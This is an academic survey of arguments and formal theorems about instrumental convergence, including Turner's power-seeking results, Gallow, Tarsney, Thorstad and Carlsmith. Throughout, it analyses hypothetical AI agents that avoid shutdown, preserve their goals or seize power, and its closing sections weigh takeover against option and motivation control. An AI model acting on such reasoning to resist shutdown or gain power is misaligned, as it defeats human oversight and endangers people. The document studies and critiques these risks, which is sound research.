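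Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, replies that nobody has an economic reason to build such an agent. He discusses a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed and that uses up the energy of one more star to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. He calls this a spectacularly bad return on investment. That is true for anyone with another use for the star, but an agent that cares only about the button loses nothing by using up the star unless its energy could have done more to keep the button pressed in some other way. So having to use up resources is a much better safeguard when an agent has many aims than when it has one. Crawford's point is about which agents people will choose to build, and he may well be right about that.

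Rivalry can give even a nearly satisfied agent a reason to seek power. Suppose two neighbours each have a 0.95 chance of keeping what they have. If only one of them arms, the other's chance falls to 0.60, while the armed neighbour's stays at 0.95. If both arm, each has a chance of 0.85. Each neighbour's result, after paying 10 for any weapons, is then:

| | The other does not arm | The other arms |
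|---|---|---|
| Does not arm | 95 | 60 |
| Arms | 85 | 75 |

Neither neighbour gains by arming if the other does not. But if one thinks the other's chance of arming is above 0.4, arming has the higher expected value. Both may then end up with 75 each, when they could have had 95. This is how Hobbes's people can have reason to seek more power without being greedy, and why a government they trust can remove that reason.

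### Sharadin on promoting a goal

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks that the case for convergence looks good only while we rely on intuition about what it is to promote a goal. He argues that neither of the two main kinds of account that philosophers have given of promotion supports it. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

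1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal such an agent might have.
3. So almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and attacks the second. Defining an act that promotes a goal as one that makes success more likely is natural, but it requires a baseline, and neither doing nothing nor not performing that act will serve. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does. Now suppose Artie would get the job by writing to either the chair or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees success,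 but makes it no more likely than not writing to the chair would.

A third suggestion compares the chance of success after the act with the chance just before it. Artie now wants tenure, and because he will very probably publish regularly, his chance of getting it before he acts is about 0.91. Publishing occasionally would lower that chance to 0.75, so it would count as setting him back, even though it is far better than never publishing, which would leave him with a chance of 0.001.

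Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only compared with some other act. Occasional publishing promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons are then comparative too, which can make alarming claims harmless. Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, almost whatever he wants, but this should worry us only if he is likely to have no other choices.

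Sharadin thinks the convergence thesis faces a dilemma. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this reason is dangerous only if the agent has no moderate option, and we could provide one, for instance by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, but many goals don't give an agent such a reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would be worse off with the million.

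He also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world more like what the goal describes. On this view, counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but acquiring a mountain of gold does not, because it leaves just as many grains uncounted. The gold might make it more likely that someone will finish the count, but that argument relies on probabilities again.

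Comparing acts with their alternatives is surely right, and the worked example does this with chances of 0.70 and 0.50. The gum example is less convincing, because a buyer with a million dollars could hire a guard for the walk to the shop. That might make success very slightly more likely, just as a further check does for the 32 paperclips. Sharadin's better reply is that having resources differs from pursuing them. Earning the million would take time, and the buyer wants gum now. He applies the same point to open-ended goals such as calculating pi. More resources may always help with these, but pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

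Suppose the attempt to gain the capability in the first row of the table succeeds only 80% of the time, and a failed attempt cuts the chance of reaching the goal to 0.10. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58. The agent gives up 10 units to gain 8, although the capability would have been worth having.

Bostrom could answer that mature technology would let an agent without rivals acquire power safely and with few resources. If so, Sharadin's point about pursuit hardly applies to an agent that has such technology and an open-ended goal. It applies much more in less favourable conditions, and he is right that Bostrom has not shown that most goals are open-ended. Gallow and others have tried to prove formally for how many goals power is useful, but whether an agent would act on a reason to pursue power is a separate question. The thesis still holds that power is useful for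 many goals, though how useful depends on the goal, the resources needed to acquire power, and the competition.

Neither philosopher needs to assume that control is valuable in itself. An agent's reason to seek control comes from the ends it would serve, and changes when those ends change. An agent that can steer stars has this kind of reason to steer galaxies only if it could achieve something there that it has reason to achieve, or needs to protect itself from someone there. An agent's ends can also give it a reason to hand power to someone else. For example, if Ines wants warm rooms and an unbroken night's sleep, she may do best to give the key to a neighbour who works nights.

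## Theorems about power and options

Bostrom supported his thesis with examples of goals for which resources are useful, and Sharadin answered with goals for which they are not. Nobody can check every possible goal, so some AI researchers have looked for a proof. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), proves that in certain simple worlds most goals make it best to keep options open. Turner and his colleagues wanted to answer people who think that fear of power-seeking machines comes from imagining machines as human. Their proof makes no assumptions about psychology. It depends on the structure of the world and on a way of counting goals, which matters a great deal for whether any particular agent has a reason to seek power.

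### The model

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of choices. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the chance of each possible next state. A policy specifies an action for every state. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state.

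Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts for γ times its size, a reward two steps away for γ² times its size, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 over an endless future. If γ is 0.99, it adds up to 100, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy earns the largest discounted total, written V*(s, γ) for an agent that starts in state s.

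Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over reward functions, each weighted by its probability. The formula uses the best policy for each reward function because power concerns what an agent could do. It subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and cannot change that. Multiplying by the fraction at the front turns the total into an average reward per step, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, power does too. Without the fraction, the total would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

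The result depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one assigns 1 to a shutdown state and 0 to every other state, shutdown has the greatest possible power.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors, each opening onto a corridor. The first corridor leads to room A, and the second leads to rooms B, C and D. The agent stays forever in whichever room it enters. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

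In the first corridor the agent has no choices left. Room A's reward is 1/2 on average, so the power of that corridor is 1/2. In the second corridor the agent can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, so the power there is 3/4. The formula gives the same answer. If γ is 0.9, the second corridor is worth on average 0.5 for the corridor itself plus 9 × 0.75 = 6.75 for the room. Subtracting the 0.5 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 leaves 0.75.

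The second door is also more likely to be optimal for a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about the room where it will end up. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the second door, so that door is optimal with probability 3/4. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the corridors instead, and for it the two doors are equally likely to be optimal. Keeping options open is therefore useful only to an agent that cares about the time when it will use them.

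Now suppose the agent knows its goal, which gives room A a reward of 0.9, B 0.6, C 0.3 and D 0.1. This agent has no reason to choose the second door. That door offers a choice of rooms, but the best of them is B, which gives 0.3 less reward than A at every step. The figure of 3/4 is an average over many goals, and this agent has only one of them. If we put only that goal into the formula, the first corridor has a power of 0.9 and the second a power of 0.6.

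An agent that will learn its goal only when it reaches the corridor does have a reason to choose the second door, because doing so gains it 1/4 per step on average. Carter's argument gives a tenant the same kind of reason to want access to the loft. The average also helps an onlooker guess what an unknown agent will do. But neither fact gives the agent that prefers room A a reason to want the other three rooms.

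### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on a particular choice of probabilities. They therefore consider what happens when we keep the rewards but shuffle them among the states. A patient agent's four rewards, for example, can go to the four rooms in 24 ways:

| Room with the highest reward | Number of arrangements | Best door |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | First |
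| B | 6 | Second |
| C | 6 | Second |
| D | 6 | Second |

They compare this to a vote in which each arrangement counts once, and here the second door wins by 18 to 6. In their sense, an inequality holds for "most" goals if at least as many arrangements favour it as oppose it, whatever rewards, or probabilities of rewards, we start with.

The first theorem is that states with more options have more power. Suppose that, by swapping the labels of some states, we can match every course the world could take from one state with a course it could take from another. Then the second state has at least as much power for most goals. In the example, swapping the two corridors and swapping A with B turns the only route through the first corridor into one of the three routes through the second.

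The second theorem is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. It applies when an agent chooses between two actions, and the options it would have after one match some or all of those it would have after the other. The agent must also have no other way of reaching the states those actions lead to. The action that leaves more options is then optimal for at least as many arrangements as the other.

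The proof starts with any arrangement of rewards for which the first door is better. Swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the second door better. Each arrangement that favors the first door therefore has its own partner that favors the second, so the first door cannot be better under more arrangements than the second.

"Most" here is weaker than in ordinary use because it allows a tie. It also counts every arrangement equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

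Another result is that if a perfectly patient agent could stay forever in a given state, but also in any of several others, most goals will lead it to end up in one of the others. Models often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so most goals give a patient agent a reason to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player dies on meeting a ghost. Most reward functions are nothing like the game's own score, but most still favour avoiding the ghost.

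The same result holds for any other single state the robot could stay in forever. For example, it will tend not to stay forever at one particular spot on the kitchen floor. But it can stop at that spot and then move on, whereas shutdown prevents it from reaching any other state.

### Where the theorems do not apply

It does not follow that agents always head for the states with the most power. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner withdraws an earlier claim of this kind after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with it. Suppose you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career but still allows you to attend college afterwards. Trade school gives you more power, 3/4 against 2/3, because it keeps all three careers open. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, one of the college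 careers will be best two times out of three, and going straight to college is the quickest way to reach it. So most goals favour the choice that gives less power. Sharadin's distinction between having resources and pursuing them applies here too, since a position of power may be too far out of the way to be worth pursuing.

Both theorems also require the options to match exactly, and critics have pointed out several ways they can fail to match, one of which involves chance. Suppose the first door leads to one room with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, while the second offers a choice of many gambles, all at even odds. No relabelling turns 0.6 into 0.5, so the theorems do not apply, however many gambles there are. Turner and colleagues state their results for worlds that include chance, but they grant that irregular probabilities make the conditions hard to meet.

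Cycles cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the first door leads to two rooms that the agent must walk between forever, and the second leads to twenty rooms, where it can stay in any one. No relabelling turns a circuit into a single room, so the theorems do not apply. Even so, the circuit can be better for a patient agent only if it includes the best of the 22 rooms, which happens in at most one arrangement out of eleven. The theorems' conclusion may therefore still be true in cases they do not cover, but it needs a separate proof.

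The most important limit for an agent deciding whether to gain power is that these results weaken when it can reverse its actions. Suppose we add a third door and let the agent step back out of the corridors. It can now reach every room whichever door it opens first, so the second theorem's condition fails. The differences in power shrink as well. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always get from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. If Ines is patient and can always fetch the boiler key from its hook, she has almost as much power when it hangs there as when it is in her pocket. She has much more reason to take it if a neighbour might otherwise take it for good.

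Finally, measuring power by the best policy gives an agent credit for plans it is very unlikely to find. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. You could buy the winning ticket, but you can't tell which one it is, so winning is hardly in your power. They suggest measuring power by the policies the agent would actually come up with. In their example there are five final outcomes, and the agent is very unlikely to discover by trial and error how to reach two of them. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2, one that can learn to reach three outcomes averages 3/4, and one that can learn to reach all five averages 5/6. By this measure, an agent gains power when it knows how to reach more outcomes, even if its environment stays the same.

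### Agents that do not choose the best

Real AI systems rarely have optimal policies, and they usually observe only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues therefore say their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that the agent chooses optimally with retargetability, which means, roughly, that changing the settings of a decision procedure can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

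Their version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. A player who values these at 10, 5 and 0 runs into the ghost. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit sends the player to that fruit instead, so for every setting that leads to death, two lead to fruit. In general, if n different swaps redirect a procedure in this way and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set of outcomes as to the smaller. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that the larger set would have at least as many settings as the smaller. For the two doors, n is 3, which matches the split of 18 to 6.

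The settings don't have to represent goals. One of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings keep the player alive. Another ignores its settings and picks a final outcome at random. It would go through the second door three times out of four, and in their sense it tends to seek power. But it has no reason to prefer that door, since nothing about the rooms counts in favour of its choice. So a tendency to end up with more options is not evidence of a reason to want them. The results don't hold for a procedure that runs into the ghost whatever its settings, because changing them doesn't change what it does.

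Turner and Tadepalli connect retargetability with competence. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notoriously difficult for AI agents, an older learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms doesn't affect where it goes. Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, can learn to reach those items, so changing the rewards can send it to a different part of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that a sufficiently advanced method would produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. They add that the results are no cause for concern if an agent's aims agree with human interests, and are less worrying if retargeting changes only the agent's immediate actions and not the final outcomes.

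Turner's more basic reservation is that rewards change a system during training without necessarily making it pursue reward, or whatever the reward function describes. He still thinks the original theorems are correct, but he now considers them practically irrelevant to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) because they give an unrealistic picture of what reward does.

### Thorstad's objections

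The philosopher David Thorstad criticised this line of work in a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He grants that power may be useful for many goals, but denies that the theorems show agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

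He argues first that the theorems support a different claim. A system's resistance to shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop it if it were already trying to disempower them, but not why it was trying to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they offer little argument for this. An agent that seeks power in their sense wants only to be well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or drink green tea.

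A defender can reply that shutdown is only one application. The theorems cover any choice with the right structure, so if seizing a resource would leave an agent with matches for all its present options and some extra ones, seizing it would be the better choice under most goals. That is fair, but someone still has to show that real conflicts over resources have that structure. They may not, because people who lose their power can no longer offer the agent anything, a possibility Dmitri Gallow has also raised. Keeping options open can even make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Under most goals, the robot should not break the vase at once, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Turner and colleagues also admit that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others, so Thorstad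 is right about what they have proved.

His next objection is that an easy change to the world would reverse the count. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the second theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. In the example of the two doors, replacing room A with thirty such states raises the probability that the best final state is behind the first door from 25% to 30/33, or about 91%.

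Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, we can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they can no longer infer much from the number of states, or from shutdown being only one state.

The second answer is better than he allows. Goals are usually about features of the world, such as how many people are well or how many paperclips exist, and the states of Dreamland do not differ in those features. Turner and Tadepalli already use such rewards for Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on which items the player holds. If all thirty states must have the same reward, Dreamland counts as one option, and the first door is again best only a quarter of the time. Shutdown would also still count as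 one option, while the rest of the world offers many that differ in ways an agent might care about. But the argument then depends on an assumption about which differences agents care about, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad's last objection is that facts about shuffled goals have no influence on an agent that already has goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he does not have the swapped values and could not easily have had them. Adding more crimes makes no difference. Suppose he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice, the same count as for the rooms, but nobody would conclude that he has a 75% chance of being a criminal. He thinks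 an intelligent agent that had learned reasonably good values would be no more likely than he is to be swayed by the number of terrible things it could do.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give the best reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. The rewards of states it never visited in training make no difference to that behaviour, so we can shuffle those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. The agent then enters an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or carry on. If there are n new states it could reach and keep returning to, then under their assumptions at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour carrying on. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. In their model, shutdown gives its reward only once, while the other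 states give theirs on every visit, so the result requires that the agent be patient and that no reward be negative.

A shuffled goal can be more than a remote possibility, since training may not rule it out. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its behaviour in training had fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end, and it had learned the wrong one.

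But the figure of 90% also requires that training pick a goal at random from all those that fit. CoinRun is poor evidence for that, because the agent carried over a simple pattern from familiar levels to unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a child who learns not to rob the neighbours does not grow up with random views about robbing strangers. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among several assumptions that they would like others to relax or test. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that it cannot return from the new state to any state it encountered in training. More generally, Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that results which need substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis. Counting the goals that fit the training cannot establish how often a trained agent would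 have a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, because that depends on how training carries over to new situations.

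## From useful power to pursued power

Power can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Bostrom's thesis and Turner's theorems are most directly about whether power is useful. To predict what an agent will do, or to say what it has most reason to do, we also need to know when power is useful enough to justify the effort of getting it.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

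1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its own power permanently and catastrophically.

Bostrom's thesis includes the claims about help and pursuit, joined by the word "implying". Thorstad adds the claim about catastrophe because arguments that power-seeking AI threatens humanity depend on it.

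Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and won't sacrifice these for a large gain. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving them all together. Suppose the captain of a sinking ship wants to see her grandchildren again and also wants her passengers to live. Taking the last seat in the lifeboat would serve the first aim and defeat the second, so we can't tell whether she will take it until we know how much each matters to her.

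Pursuing some power is also very different from pursuing all of it. Thorstad hopes his employer will pay him every month, but few people rob banks, and fewer still try to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

A machine might have none of these human scruples, but defenders of the argument for catastrophe have to show that we are likely to build agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that want something else so much that it outweighs their concern. Thorstad agrees that AI agents will probably have some goals we would rather they didn't have. But such a goal can be harmless, as when an agent cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

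### An agent with random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* draws the same distinction as Sharadin between having resources and pursuing them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he values the time it would take to become one more than the money. People sometimes say that a superintelligent agent "will be incentivised" to gain resources. Gallow complains that the phrase can mean either that resources would help the agent or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. He says people argue for the first claim and then assume the second.

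Some reply that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. How much the agent minds delay or failure does depend on its desires, but how long an attempt takes and how often it fails depend on its ability.

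To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what it wants. He gives each way the world could turn out a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia. He treats these numbers as random draws with the same average for every world. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and knowing one world's number doesn't help us predict any other's. A "world" here includes what Sia does along the way, so Sia can dislike a means as well as an end. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might hate to stop calculating in order to seize more computers.

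Gallow then asks which act would best satisfy Sia's desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is cornering the world's copper and the other is dancing. But he finds three biases when there are more than two acts or a series of choices.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia can choose between an act with a known outcome and two gambles, each with even odds of two outcomes. If the value of each outcome is a random number, a gamble's value is the average of two such numbers, so it tends to be less extreme. The certain act is therefore more likely than either gamble to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the numbers come from a normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. This bias toward the certain act is small, and Gallow sees no reason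 to think that it favours gaining technology or intelligence, since an agent can't easily foresee what it will do once it is more intelligent.

Suppose an agent, Sia, can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will choose the first prize. If it keeps them, it can get whichever prize it now prefers. Even if Sia also cares about whether its desires change, keeping them lets it choose between two possible worlds, while changing them leaves only one. If the values Sia assigns to these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times out of three.

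As with the two doors, Sia tends to prefer the act that leaves more options open. If it is offered a different prize on each of five days and can take only one, it will pass up the first day's prize four times out of five.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or greater intelligence. In one of his examples, a bias towards having more choices makes Sia more likely to risk death. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of Sia's available plans begin with a round of roulette, because only roulette leads to further choices, so all else equal Sia is more likely to play. Getting rid of humans also wouldn't clearly give Sia more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

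When Sia faces a series of choices and can commit itself in advance, the "acts" in Gallow's result about pairs of acts are whole plans. Any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but their first steps may not be equally likely to be wise. If 900 of 1,000 equally promising plans begin with buying a better tool, then buying the tool has a 90% chance of being the right first step.

Gallow's result also depends heavily on the condition that the number assigned to one world is independent of the number assigned to another. Suppose Sia can either choose between two nearly identical worlds or choose between two very different ones. Gallow's method treats these as equally good positions. But if goals are usually about features of the world, as the reply to Thorstad's Dreamland assumed, most agents will value nearly identical worlds about equally and gain very little from choosing between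 them. The ability to make large changes is then worth more than the ability to make small ones, and large changes usually take resources.

### Ranking positions by power

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is more truth in Bostrom's thesis than Gallow allows. He takes power to be the ability to affect how likely outcomes are. At any point in a series of choices, an agent can bring about a range of "lotteries", each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome. The agent has more power at points where this range is wider.

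He too considers an agent with random goals, but he assumes less about how they arise. The process that generates the goals must treat all outcomes alike, give every possible set of goals some chance, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He defines three degrees to which a kind of power can be a convergent instrumental goal. It is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose more of it as less, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose more, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose more.

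Suppose one rail ticket is valid only for Leeds and another is valid for Leeds or York. The second ticket's range includes all of the first's, plus York. A traveller who prefers York will choose the second ticket, and one who prefers Leeds can pick either, so power of this sort is strictly convergent. If a position instead extends the agent's range so that it can do a little better at whatever it was aiming at, the preference becomes absolute. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power sometimes come close to this.

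Tarsney uses these results to defend some of the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and can get other things by acting. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it, so the information never narrows the agent's range. Gallow's objection to arguments like these is that free power is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are, and nobody predicts that superintelligent robots will go around collecting birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also apply to power that isn't free, since an agent will run at least a small risk to reach a position that widens its range in every direction.

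The trouble is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney shows that positions of this kind often can't be ranked by power at all, unless we know something about what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the rest has a chance of 1/6. Here is what the two positions are worth to two different agents:

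| What the agent wants | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good (1) and one is terrible (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good (1) and three are worthless (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that protects it against disaster, while one that is hard to please prefers a position that gives it a better chance of getting its favourite outcome. Neither position is simply more powerful. We could rank them with a score, but Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions would correctly predict random agents' choices in every case. An agent may therefore have a strong reason to want one kind of power and no reason to want another, so advice to "seek power" would often not help it decide what to do.

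Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have both kinds of power in the table, and no other position could suit its goals better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent's best outcome has a value of 1 and its worst 0, and that a failed attempt at absolute power would leave it with the worst. An agent that can otherwise expect 0.3 should make the attempt if the chance of success is above 30%, while one that can otherwise expect 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore thinks that most agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power will be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require a great sacrifice. In a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power, we may learn rather little from the thesis.

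Tarsney leaves two further gaps open. An agent might dislike seeking power in itself, although he suspects that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it just as likely to like seeking power. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of the others'.

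Gallow repeatedly notes that an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Tarsney points out that for anyone worried about catastrophe, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is far too high. Both are right, but neither argues that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything like random. Without that premise, their results can't be used to estimate how often such agents will seek power.

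### Whether an agent must keep its goals

Gallow finds that Sia tends to keep its desires, assuming that it judges the future by its current desires. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to judge the future this way. Their timing argument led to a long exchange on LessWrong, an online forum, where one critic discussed the case of Marian.

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. According to the timing argument, she is never instrumentally irrational. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal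 then and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it.

Southan replies that Marian can foresee that the wall will stay half painted and regard this as irrelevant, because painting it will no longer be her goal by then. Whether this reply works seems to depend on what she wants. If she wants the wall to be blue, leaving it half painted is a failure by the standard she holds on the first day, whatever she thinks on the second. It isn't a failure if she wants only to satisfy whatever wishes she has at the time. Many goals are like wanting the wall to be blue. A father who wants his daughter to finish school wants her to finish even if he stops caring about it. Tastes are often different, and someone who might stop liking stamps has no need to prevent that change.

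Another critic pointed out that an agent which judged each period by the goals it had then would want to switch at once to a very easy goal. Southan denies that his argument has this result, because he claims only that dropping a goal doesn't dissatisfy an agent, not that it satisfies the agent. He also describes his target as narrow. The argument doesn't rule out, for example, that AI agents might keep their goals because people built them to resemble humans.

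### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that power-seeking AI could disempower humanity, and Thorstad criticizes one of his formulations. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith concedes that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now agrees that showing an agent has *some* incentive to seek power is not enough. He lists conditions under which an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it would seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

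Some of the conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, and its behaviour must come from this planning. It must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and seizing power must be among the options it considers. Other conditions concern motivation. The AI must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, and the period it cares about must be long enough for it to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help.

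Carlsmith expects capable AI agents to meet these conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AI systems that can run an experiment, complete a week's coding project or manage a business, and a system can't do these things well unless it plans, carries out its plans and aims at results. Understanding how power works and searching widely for creative plans seem to come with the same abilities. He is less sure that systems will have long time horizons, since many useful tasks are short. But some are long, such as helping a company grow over five years, and a system could also acquire a long horizon by accident. For example, a system trained to be harmless might come to care about harm in the distant future. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions.

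The remaining conditions concern incentives, and here Carlsmith thinks the argument is much less clear. He imagines an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to leave her normal life and go on the run. What she should do depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she dreads getting caught (failure aversion), and how happy she is in her job (satisfaction). If *p* is her chance of success, a rough formula for the value of the theft to her is

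value of theft = p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion

She has most reason, by her own lights, to steal if this exceeds her satisfaction with the job. With some invented numbers:

| Situation | p | Ambition | Inhibition | Failure aversion | Value of theft | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.50 | 60 | 20 | 50 | −5 | 30 |
| Success almost certain | 0.99 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 39 | 30 |
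| Almost certain, strong scruples | 0.99 | 60 | 45 | 50 | 14 | 30 |
| Almost certain, better job | 0.99 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 39 | 45 |

She wants the money equally badly in all four rows but steals in only one. An employer could prevent the theft by improving the locks, hiring someone with scruples, or paying more. Carlsmith calls changing what an agent can do "option control" and changing what it wants "motivation control". He thinks AI safety researchers have focused too much on the extremes, either security that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives or an AI we could trust with any amount of power. Societies use both kinds of control to prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

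The classic argument for catastrophe avoids most of this by assuming an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little need to worry about failure. Its inhibitions would also matter less, because if it disliked one route, it could probably find another that it didn't mind. To choose takeover, it would then need to value the result only slightly more than its best alternative. Tarsney reaches much the same conclusion about near-absolute power.

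In Thorstad's bank robbery example, he would get away with it but still wouldn't do it. Carlsmith's point about alternative routes answers only objections to particular methods. A thief who hates violence can look for a bank he can rob without any, but someone who objects to taking other people's money will object to every robbery. An AI that minded people losing control of their future would likewise object to every plan for taking over, however gentle. Much therefore depends on whether AI agents will care about the outcome itself or will only have learned to avoid particular ways of reaching it.

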